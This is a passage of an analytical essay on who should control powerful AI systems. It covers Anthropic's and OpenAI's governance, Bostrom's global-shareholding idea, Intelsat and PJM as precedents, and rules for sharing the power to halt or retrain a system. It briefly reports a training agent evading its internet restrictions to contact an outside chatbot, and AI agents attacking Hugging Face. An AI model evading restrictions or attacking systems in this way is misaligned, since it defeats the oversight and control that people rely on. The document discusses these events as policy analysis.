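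The board had the legal right to decide, but the staff and investors could reverse its decision because the company was worth little without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of dependence keeps institutions responsive, although here it protected a chief executive and not the public. This dependence may not last. Anthropic says Claude already "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development work, and a company that needed few researchers would lose less if they walked out. The formal rules about who can dismiss whom would then matter more than they did in 2023.

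Some critics think boards of this kind have too much power. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. The legal scholar Jesse Fried called that arrangement "ill-considered", because the board could harm Unilever as much as it liked and was very hard to remove. A board that answers to nobody can ignore the public as well as investors.

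Elected officials played a larger part in OpenAI's later restructuring. In December 2024 the company proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

According to OpenAI, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. It held about 26 per cent of the shares at the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft. Later share sales may have changed those figures, but the Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. A safety committee of the Foundation can also halt the release of a model. However, the two boards had almost the same members, so if the Foundation had overruled the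 company, its directors would mostly have been reversing their own decisions.

The attorneys general had this influence because OpenAI began as a charity. They would not have had it over a company that had always belonged to shareholders, such as Anthropic.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that about 980 million shares sold at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for the sale, describes five classes of share. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of them was for sale.

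| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors, including the founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |
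| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Class F consists of a single share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share's weight adjusts at every vote, so selling more shares does not dilute it. If the holders of Class A shares cast 1,000 million votes, the founders' share counts for about 1,004 million. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four founders who agree can settle most shareholder questions. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among the Class A votes.

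Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' own Class A shares, which total about 1.7 billion. The founders therefore control the general vote while owning roughly 13 per cent of the company at the offer price. The first draft of the filing did not give them this power, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), but a later draft did. The power has no fixed end date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment.

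The trust can outvote the founders on the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic intends to have five of them, with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it elects.

In October, shortly before the share sale, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the four board seats that give the trust its majority was empty. Under the rules at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have cast the deciding vote if the remaining six directors had split evenly. The trustees also choose their own successors, under an agreement that was not public.

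Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its independence may therefore matter most when the founders disagree with each other or with their staff, though no known dispute has yet tested it.

Small investors gained very little power from Anthropic's share sale. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to a fifth of the offering for them. The offering was about 7 per cent of the company at the offer price, so small investors could buy at most about 1.5 per cent of the company, with roughly 1 per cent of the general votes.

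These arrangements protect Anthropic's mission from investors who want quicker profits. The public may benefit a great deal if the trustees and founders are wise, but nobody outside the company can replace either group. Even after the founders' share ends, shareholders could not quickly replace the directors they elect. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, a structure companies once used to resist hostile takeovers.

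### A pledge to pause, and the pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, divided models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities outran the safeguards. Employees told one critic that the policy bound the company in advance, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before he sailed past the sirens.

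In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this pledge with a weaker one. The third version of the policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot show that the risks are acceptable. The best argument for the change is that a pause by one careful developer might hand the lead to a careless one. But a binding pledge should hold even when the company that made it later wants to drop it. Anthropic's board could amend the policy whenever it judged that the reasons for it had changed, and nobody outside the company could do much to stop it.

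Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. On 18 August, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

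OpenAI then found that, on 20 September, an agent in training had evaded its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. It announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also reportedly shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

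These pauses suggest that a company will sometimes put safety before speed. They were probably expensive, and Anthropic made its own after dropping its promise to do so. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. The pauses also followed incidents, whereas the 2023 pledge was supposed to stop training before a dangerous model caused harm.

On the day of the share sale, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace its training and releases for as long as safety required, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had interpreted the company's filing three weeks earlier to mean that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. If a statement like this is misleading, an investor might be able to sue, but a member of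 the public who relied on it could not.

Control over votes also does not remove pressure from suppliers. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. That is slightly more than its annualised third-quarter revenue. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the share sale, so it could afford a pause of some months, but a pause of several years would be much harder.

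### The White House accord and the outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for superintelligence. The auditor and the committee are supposed to check the company. A few days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a government force on superintelligence.

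The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would risk bad publicity and displeasing the government, which could be serious for a company that sells to it. But the president could overlook a breach by a company he favoured. The Illinois audits described earlier at least rest on a law that the attorney general can enforce.

Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators who see training as it happens could notice a problem months before an auditor who visits once a year. This would make it easier for the regulator to observe an operator, but neither promise sets a legal penalty for a company that later sends the evaluators away.

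How much the evaluators could achieve depends on the terms they work under. Suppose an evaluator at the company that runs the appointments service finds that a new model delays patients in remote districts. The managers can ignore her if she may report only to them, but if she may publish without their permission, patients and parliament can act on her findings. She would have a share in control only if the company could not release the model until somebody independent had settled her objection. It would also help if a body other than the company appointed and paid her.

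### Bostrom's plan to sell shares to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants to use share ownership itself to involve more people. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under a model with five elements:

- People, funds and governments around the world can buy shares.
- Laws and other safeguards make it hard for any government to seize the company.
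- The company has stronger internal governance than an ordinary large company, such as a board that meets more often and has its own means of oversight.
- The host government sets rules for responsible development, or works with the company as a partner.
- Countries add international agreements where these are useful and achievable.

Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. If there is one, governments could subsidise it, restrict its competitors and let it buy them. This would deliberately create a centralised AI system.

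Bostrom argues that property laws, which are old and familiar, may survive a crisis better than an institution invented for AGI. Rich and powerful shareholders would have a reason to defend those laws. Rival countries could buy part of the leading project instead of racing against it, though he doubts that shares alone would persuade them to stop. Existing companies could also adopt the model quickly, whereas governments might need years to agree on a treaty.

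Bostrom also argues that his model would include more people than a project owned by the American government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at about 0.89 for global wealth and 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. If Americans, who make up 4.2 per cent of humanity, owned a national AGI project equally and everyone else owned none of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

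On this measure, open investment is slightly less unequal than American nationalisation. The result depends heavily on which alternative is chosen for comparison, since a project owned equally by everyone on Earth would score 0. Bostrom accepts that more inclusive projects are conceivable, but doubts that those now in power would agree to them or that an international body could run one competitively.

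The calculation also assumes that ownership and influence go together, but Bostrom would allow share classes with different votes. In his illustration, each Class A share carries 1 vote, each Class B share 10 and each Class C share 1,000. If a company issued 1,000 million Class A shares, 10 million Class B and 2 million Class C, the Class C holders would own 0.2 per cent of the company and cast about 65 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says that votes, like ownership, should ideally be widely spread. Anthropic's sale brought the company closer to his model in who can own shares, but much less so in who makes its decisions.

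### Wealth and the host government

The most obvious objection is that richer people can buy more shares. The richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and most patients in a poor country could not buy a single share. Bostrom concedes that these patients would have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under an American government project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf and decide democratically how to vote. Tax revenue from the company's profits would also benefit people who own no shares.

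These replies are more convincing about sharing money than about sharing votes, because taxation gives people without shares no say in how the company acts. A fund that buys shares for people would give them a say only if they could direct or replace its managers. Three fund managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) already control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom likens them to elected representatives. But citizens have equal votes and can remove their representatives, while savers can usually only move their money, and those with more savings have more influence.

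Selling shares widely could also bring a huge windfall to founders and early investors, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks they endangered the public by building the technology. A government could tax these gains heavily and still follow Bostrom's model, as long as the tax did not amount to confiscation.

Another objection is that the host government keeps the final power. It can pass new laws, limit sales and, if determined enough, take over the company. Bostrom points out that American defence companies are privately owned, yet the government controls much of what they do by buying their products, vetting their staff and restricting their exports. He accepts that investors in an AGI company might fear losing control in the same way, even if the government never formally seized the company.

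He suggests several protections. The host could promise in laws and treaties not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes. The company could spread its data centres across several countries, and those countries could seize the data centres on their soil if the host broke its word. Investors at home would also have a reason to oppose expropriation.

These protections would make seizure harder, but a government that saw the system as vital to its survival might go ahead anyway. They also have to leave the government strong enough to stop dangerous work, since Bostrom relies on it for regulation. The line between regulation and seizure would be hard to maintain in a crisis, because officials could enter the same data centre either to suspend training for safety or to make the system serve the state.

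### A share of the profits or a vote on conduct

A government can own part of an AI company and still have little say in what the company does. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Taxpayers may gain if the shares rise, but the stake gave them almost no new control over the company.

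A public wealth fund holds investments for a whole population. Alaska's fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, but residents do not vote at the meetings of the companies it invests in. Norway's fund votes its shares under rules that elected politicians set, so Norwegians have some indirect influence over those companies.

AI companies could give shares to such a fund. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei lists a recent contribution of 5 per cent in stock to a public benefit fund among the costly things Anthropic has done. At the offer price, Anthropic is worth roughly $1.1 trillion, so a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $55 billion, or about $7 for each person alive. Even a generous stake would give each person little, and people could spend its returns only if the company paid dividends or the fund sold shares.

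A claim on profits can also give people a reason to tolerate bad conduct. Suppose a fund for all forty million patients owns 5 per cent of the company that runs the appointments service. The company closes its remote clinics and makes an extra £100 million. The fund's share is £5 million, or 12.5 pence for each patient. City patients gain slightly, while remote patients get the same amount but lose their clinics. Remote patients need a vote on the closure much more than they need the money.

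| Arrangement | Claim on profits | Vote on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Government stake | Yes, through the treasury | Only if the shares carry votes and the government is free to use them |
| Public wealth fund | Yes, through dividends or public spending | The fund's managers may vote, usually without asking citizens |
| Democratic company governance | Not necessarily | Yes, in proportion to the seats that the public fills |

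Democratic company governance gives people other than investors a formal role in choosing directors. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, employees fill half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. If the board is evenly split, the chair has a second vote, and the shareholders' side can ensure that the chair is one of its members. This system gives workers real influence, but their interests can differ from the public's. For example, receptionists might want to slow down an automated service that patients like.

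Anthropic's Class T share is one possible model for giving the public a stronger role. It carries no claim on profits, but it lets its holder choose a majority of the board. A company that ran the appointments service could issue the same kind of share to a panel of patients and other citizens, who could be elected by the public or chosen by lot. The panel would appoint directors, question them and replace them if they neglected remote districts, without having to manage the queue itself.

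Like Frazier's council, the panel would need its own experts. It would also need the right to see the company's records. The company's charter would have to stop the other shareholders from cancelling the share or creating new seats to outvote it. The panel's directors would also need staff and suppliers who would keep working under them, which OpenAI's board did not have in 2023.

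## Could countries or member groups own the system jointly?

The people or governments who depend on a system could own it together and divide the votes among themselves. A panel of patients that chooses a company's directors, by contrast, still shares the company with its investors. Two organisations have done something similar to joint ownership. Intelsat ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites for a group of governments. PJM schedules power plants across much of the eastern United States for its members, who include the plants' owners and their customers.

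### Intelsat's temporary bargain

In 1960 the American telephone company AT&T told regulators it planned to build a satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), written by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, explains why the American government chose to share a network with other countries instead. The government wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. It also wanted satellites to reach developing countries, where AT&T had little commercial reason to go, and it needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology. A U.S. Senate report adds that individual companies would not take the risk, although AT&T's plans suggest that at least one was willing.

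In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. The Americans had kept the negotiations away from the United Nations, where they feared Soviet delays and a system of one vote per country. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, estimated from telephone traffic. The United States made the most calls, so it began with just over 60 per cent of the votes. Later members could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

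For fourteen kinds of important decision, the Americans still needed support from members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

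The Americans had promised to renegotiate in return for their early majority. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. It ended Comsat's management of the system after a transition period and capped any one member's vote at 40 per cent of the total.

The text survives in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Each member's share of the investment matched its share of the use, and everybody paid the same rate for the same type of service. If the board could not agree unanimously on an important question, it could decide in either of two ways:

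- at least four governors voted in favour and held two-thirds of the votes between them; or
- all but three of the governors voted in favour, however few votes they held.

A member with 40 per cent could block the first kind of majority alone, because everyone else had only 60 per cent. To block the second, it had to persuade three other governors. Members that used the satellites too little to earn a seat could combine their shares to get one, and five from the same region could usually share a governor even if they hardly used the system. Each country also had one vote in an assembly, though the assembly mostly dealt with general policy.

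The American share continued to fall as other countries' use grew. In 1996 GAO, the American government's audit office, put it at 19 per cent, which was still the largest share. Comsat held 21.8 per cent at the end, in July 2001, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004).

### Why the governments sold it

Governments had protected Intelsat from competition because a global satellite system was expensive and risky. By the 1980s private companies could afford to build one. President Reagan decided in 1984 to allow competitors, and PanAmSat began launching satellites in 1988. Intelsat lost more business to undersea fibre-optic cables.

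Hecker (2005) told Congress in *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* that the new companies considered competition with Intelsat unfair. Nobody could sue Intelsat, and many countries did not tax it. Its owners were mostly state telephone companies, many of which also decided which satellite operators could enter their national markets. Some owners wanted a change too, because decisions between governments took too long. Forethought adds that Intelsat could not charge poor countries more than rich ones, so competition in rich countries forced it to cut prices everywhere. The United States also had less interest in winning over developing countries after the Cold War.

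The US Congress passed a law calling for privatisation in 2000, and a private company took over the satellites in 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that poorer countries kept their connections.

Intelsat's members owned their ground stations, and they could move their traffic once rival satellites and cables appeared, although some would have had to replace equipment. Members of a shared AI system might not be able to switch in this way, and they could not if the project banned its rivals.

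Allocating votes by use would also work badly for AI. A country or company could run a million extra AI agents to increase its share, whereas governments could not easily invent millions of international telephone calls. In the national appointments service, the regions whose people saw doctors most often would get the most votes. Remote districts have few clinics, so they would get few votes and have little say in fixing that shortage.

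### PJM: shared rules for a central computer

PJM's daily work is closer to that of a centralised AI system. It owns neither the power plants nor the power lines. Plant owners tell it how much electricity they can supply and at what price. Its computers work out the cheapest combination that will meet demand without overloading any line, and send out new instructions about every five minutes. Around 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, depend on the result.

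It has more than 1,000 members in five sectors: owners of transmission lines, owners of power plants, local distributors, other suppliers such as traders, and customers. In the two senior committees, each sector has one vote, which is split in proportion to how its members voted. Most important proposals need two-thirds, or about 3.33 of the five votes. A proposal with unanimous support from three sectors, 30 per cent support from the fourth and none from the fifth gets 3.3 votes and fails. Any two sectors can block a proposal if all their members vote against it.

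Giving each sector an equal vote stops the largest group from winning simply by having more members. In the appointments service, patients, doctors, hospitals, districts and taxpayers could each have one vote. Forty million patients would then count the same as a few hundred hospitals, which protects the hospitals but may seem unfair to patients. Whoever defines the sectors can also influence the outcome, for example by putting private clinics in a sector of their own. At PJM, households have no direct vote, although public officials who represent consumers can vote in the customers' sector.

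An independent board oversees PJM. Members elect the board, but no one on it may have a financial interest in any member's business. The board can send many proposed market rules to the federal energy regulator even if the members reject them, but other changes need the members' consent.

A sharp rise in electricity demand from data centres, many of them for AI, has strained this arrangement. In July 2024 the price PJM's customers pay to guarantee future supplies rose about ninefold in one auction. In May 2025 members refused to re-elect the board's chair and another board member. That November they voted on about a dozen plans for connecting large data centres, and none won two-thirds support. The vote was only advisory, and the board announced its own plan in January 2026. Meanwhile, several state governors demanded a role in choosing the board, and Pennsylvania's governor threatened to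 withdraw his state from PJM.

A two-thirds rule protects minorities from changes they dislike, but demand can keep growing while members argue. When PJM's members could not agree, the power to decide passed to its board. PJM has a regulator above it that can reject an unreasonable rule, but a joint project between governments would have no such regulator unless the governments created one.

### An Intelsat for AGI

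MacAskill proposes a joint project of this kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the proposal tentative and its details "almost certainly off-base", and he does not plan to develop it further. It is still worth examining because it includes numbers, which few proposals on this scale do.

The project would have nine founding countries. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to producing advanced computer chips. Taiwan makes most of these chips, but MacAskill does not include it as a founder, so that China can join more easily later. He assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder.

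The members would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban other comparable projects in their countries. Non-members could remain "in good standing" if they trained no such models without permission and did not attack members. In return, they would receive some of the profits, access to the project's models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

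| Who holds the shares | Share of the project | Can they vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries can, but companies and individuals cannot |

Half of the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would be split equally among them, and the other half would be split by population. If 150 countries qualified, a country with a tenth of their combined population would receive about 0.53 per cent of the total. It is unclear whether these shares carry votes, because countries would receive them without investing, and board seats are for countries that have provided more than 1 per cent of the investment.

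### Who could outvote whom?

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says this is intentional, because limiting other countries' influence to a few matters should make the plan less bureaucratic and easier for Americans to accept.

A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Major decisions include limits on what the AI constitution may say, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and changes to the treaty. Any four founders could block one. For example, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, which have about 90 million people between them, could do so. The United States could also block a major decision on its own if every share carried a vote, since the others would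 have only 48 per cent of the votes.

The two-thirds rule is weaker than it looks because its effect depends on who buys the remaining 23 per cent. The figures below are calculated from the published terms and assume that shares without votes are excluded from the total.

| Who buys the 23% | Do the shares for countries in good standing carry votes? | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
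| Countries | Yes | 52 of 100 (52%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |
| Companies | Yes | 52 of 77 (67.5%) | 67 of 77 (87%) |
| Countries | No | 52 of 90 (57.8%) | 67 of 90 (74.4%) |
| Companies | No | 52 of 67 (77.6%) | 67 of 67 (100%) |

If countries buy all the available shares and everyone votes, the nine founders only just reach two-thirds. If one of them disagrees, the others would probably need votes from outside the group. If companies buy the 23 per cent, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the rule requiring six founders to agree prevents it from acting alone. That rule is in MacAskill's main proposal but not in the attached draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies were the buyers, the draft would therefore let the United States rewrite the AI constitution or the treaty alone.

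The members could close this gap by requiring two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes. The United States would then always need partners. But if companies held 23 per cent and countries in good standing could not vote, only 67 per cent of the shares could ever support a proposal, so one small founder could probably stop any major decision. PJM's members have struggled to agree even without each having a veto. Intelsat's cap of 40 per cent, with its second way of reaching a decision, avoids both problems, though it would be harder to get the US government to accept it.

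Ordinary decisions can also settle major ones in advance. If the United States chooses the training data, the staff and the tests by simple majority, and then asks the other founders to approve a finished model, they can refuse it but cannot easily obtain a different one. Members would also argue over whether a decision was major. Intelsat's chairman settled similar disputes, and two-thirds of the governors could overrule him. MacAskill's plan would need a comparable procedure, along with ways to stop the United States from taking over the data centres, half of which would be on its soil. He suggests splitting the model weights between founders and giving each founder a shutdown switch.

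### Would one country, the UN or a citizens' assembly do better?

| | Legitimacy | Speed | Feasibility | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project of one state | Weak outside that state | Fast | High for a state with enough chips and money | Its own leaders could take control |
| Intelsat for AGI | Wider, but most people have no seat | Fast on ordinary matters, slower on major ones | Depends on American consent | The United States could dominate |
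| UN-led project | Strongest among governments | Slow | Low | Powerful states could obstruct it, and authoritarian states would gain influence |
| Global citizens' assembly | Potentially strongest among citizens | Weeks for one question, probably years to set up | Low without powerful governments behind it | Organisers, experts and the states that enforce its decisions could steer it |

An AGI project run by one country has political support in the United States. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Such a project could act without asking allies, but if the government running it became authoritarian, nobody inside the project would have a formal right to object.

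A UN-led project would represent far more of humanity, but any permanent member of the Security Council could stop it if the Council had to approve its decisions. Giving each country one vote would avoid the veto, but it would favour people in small countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) estimates that people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Weighting votes by population would be fairer to individuals, but it would give a great deal of power to some governments that do not let their own people vote freely.

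*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by the campaign group One Project, proposes that citizens decide instead. People chosen by lottery would sit in a Global AI Assembly, which would set goals and forbid unacceptable risks. Experts would turn its decisions into technical standards. The assembly would not build a single AI system, but it could hold voting shares in AI companies for the public. Local assemblies would handle local questions, such as whether a town should accept a data centre.

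One Project relies on existing governments for most of the enforcement, which they could carry out by withholding advanced chips, regulating companies, or attaching conditions to subsidies. One Project argues that China would not need to take part, because a few democracies already control the supply of the most advanced chips. That may be true for now, but those democracies would then decide how far to enforce the assembly's wishes. They include most of the founders in MacAskill's plan, so the same governments could hold much of the power under both plans.

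One Project also overstates the strength of its precedents. It describes the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate as binding, but the French government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. It models the new body on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can report a country that breaks the rules but cannot punish it. The agency's board of governors reports serious cases to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

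Joint ownership does not have to involve governments. One Project mentions PublicAI, a Swiss group building AI infrastructure as a cooperative owned by its users. In a typical cooperative, each member has one vote, whatever they spend. A cooperative could give patients real control over an appointments service, but it would be very difficult to raise enough money from members to train a leading model.

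### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Forethought argues that whoever builds AGI first could end up governing far more than an AI system. In its scenario, a project succeeds in making its AGI obedient, and somebody has to decide who the AGI should obey. The obvious answer is the project's own board. If the AGI then sped up AI research so much that it soon produced superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from catching up. Its board would then decide what happened to the world, even if it chose to give power back.

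Each step could fail. Engineers may be unable to make the AGI obey, in which case the board would not control it either. Progress may slow because chips or electricity are scarce, or because experiments take time. Competitors may be only a few months behind, or other countries may threaten war or stop selling essential equipment before the project becomes too strong. Forethought accepts that nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be, but claims the possibility is serious enough to affect how people design the project now.

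Rules that are adequate for a business would not be enough for a project that could become a government. Company boards have no experience of controlling political power, and a chief executive with a superintelligent system might ignore the board. Forethought therefore prefers a project run by governments, and by several democracies rather than one, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian.

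Forethought also defends leaving most countries out, arguing that avoiding a dictatorship matters much more than including everybody. Moving from one ruler to a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while extending it to all eight billion multiplies that number by only 80. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9 per cent of humanity. But the comparison measures the diversity of views within the government, and it gives the other 91 per cent little reason to accept being governed by a coalition they cannot vote out.

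Forethought would fix each country's share of the votes in advance so that no country could gain power by creating more voters. AI might allow populations, perhaps including digital citizens, to grow very quickly. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed, which is one reason to review them.

### Should the arrangement have an end date?

The draft treaty for an Intelsat for AGI is temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. A temporary agreement is quicker to negotiate, because countries can postpone the hardest questions. It also avoids making early guesses permanent, since people will know more about AGI once they have experience with it and may be able to use AI to help design better institutions.

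Intelsat shows that a dominant country can keep a promise to give up its majority. But the Americans expected their technical lead to shrink, cared more about controlling the early decisions than the later ones, and tried to prolong the interim period. AGI could instead increase the leader's advantage every year, and Forethought recognises that the United States would then be less willing to make the same bargain.

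Five years could also be far too long. If the project gained overwhelming power within months of developing AGI, the other members would have no bargaining power left when negotiations began. They would be safer if the first treaty already contained the later terms. For example, the American share of the votes could fall automatically to 40 per cent one year after AGI, unless six founders agreed to delay the change.

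The members also need to specify in the treaty what happens if the talks fail. If the old terms continue, whoever benefits from them has a reason to delay. If the project's authority to train or deploy new models expires at the deadline, every member has a reason to agree, but one member could threaten to let the deadline pass. If the system ran hospitals, the members would have to keep existing services going while they negotiated.

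### A joint monopoly is still a monopoly

MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly, at least for a short time, so that it can slow down without a rival overtaking it. Even a few months could help researchers find and correct a dangerous fault. Joint control is supposed to make this monopoly safe. Critics of centralisation reply that gathering the chips, researchers and model weights of nine countries into one project and banning competitors would give far more power to anyone who took it over.

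*Should there be just one western AGI project* concludes that centralising the work is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. MacAskill also lists concentration of power among his main hesitations. Forethought acknowledges that a coalition has a better chance than a single country of becoming a world government, since it would start with more military strength and fewer outside countries could resist it.

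Joint control reduces some dangers. Suppose each of the nine founders independently had a 10 per cent chance of turning authoritarian. The chance that at least six would do so is less than 1 in 10,000, and six is the number needed to meet the founder requirement for a major decision. But the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so the risk for those would still be 10 per cent. The risks also would not be independent, because the same economic crisis or wave of propaganda could affect all nine at once.

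Even nine healthy democracies might make agreements at the expense of others. They could keep the best medical systems for their own citizens, use AI to win trade negotiations, or help one another watch protesters at home. Each government would protect its own interests, but nobody on the board would have a duty to protect a Kenyan patient or a German who disagreed with the German government. Countries outside the group might decide that stealing the weights or attacking a data centre was safer than waiting, which is why MacAskill offers them profits and promises. But countries with no vote would have to trust those promises even after the project had become strong enough to break them.

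A narrower monopoly would reduce these dangers. The draft treaty would let members train a very large model (more than 10²⁷ computing operations) outside the project if the project approved and inspectors could confirm that the model could not automate AI research. Germany could then build its own system for hospital appointments and keep it if the project collapsed or turned against Germany. But the draft does not list these approvals among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently refuse Germany's request on its own.

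## How could many parties share the power to stop or change the system?

Suppose nine regions jointly own the national appointments service, and seven of them vote to withdraw a new version that makes remote patients wait longer. But all the computers are in one of the other two regions, and its engineers leave the new version running. The seven regions could ask a court to send in the police, whereas the nine founding countries of an Intelsat for AGI would have no higher authority that could enforce such a vote.

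*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) separates the legal authority to stop an AI system from the technical capacity to do it, and finds that different parties often hold them. Someone could halt an AI agent at six places: the model, its connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the electricity supply. A halt at one place can leave work running at another. If the regions stopped the appointments model, cancellations it had already issued might still reach patients.

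Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked a technical way to stop it when the harm was physical or the system was an agent, and mostly lacked the authority to stop it in cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased risk scores. Reported cases are not a random sample and language models make mistakes, so these findings are only a rough guide.

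### Four powers and four thresholds

Sharing control of a system means sharing at least four powers. The rules in the last column are illustrations.

| Power | What it allows | Main danger | Possible rule for nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Keeping the approved version in use | A few regions cut off everyone's service | Five renew permission every three months |
| Retrain | Changing the model's weights | The new version serves some regions at the others' expense | Six approve the training plan, and later the finished model |
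| Halt | Stopping the system for a limited time | Nobody acts in time, or a minority uses halts as blackmail | Three can stop it for three days |
| Amend | Changing the rules, including these thresholds | The winners of one vote make their control permanent | Seven agree in two votes a year apart |

Every threshold also gives some members a veto. If retraining requires six regions to agree, any four can prevent it. A delay in retraining is tolerable because the old version keeps working while the regions argue. If halting also required six, four regions could keep a dangerous system running.

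Suppose each region holds a key, six keys are needed, and the regions decide independently. If each approves a proper request with probability 0.7, the chance that exactly k of them approve is

C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ,

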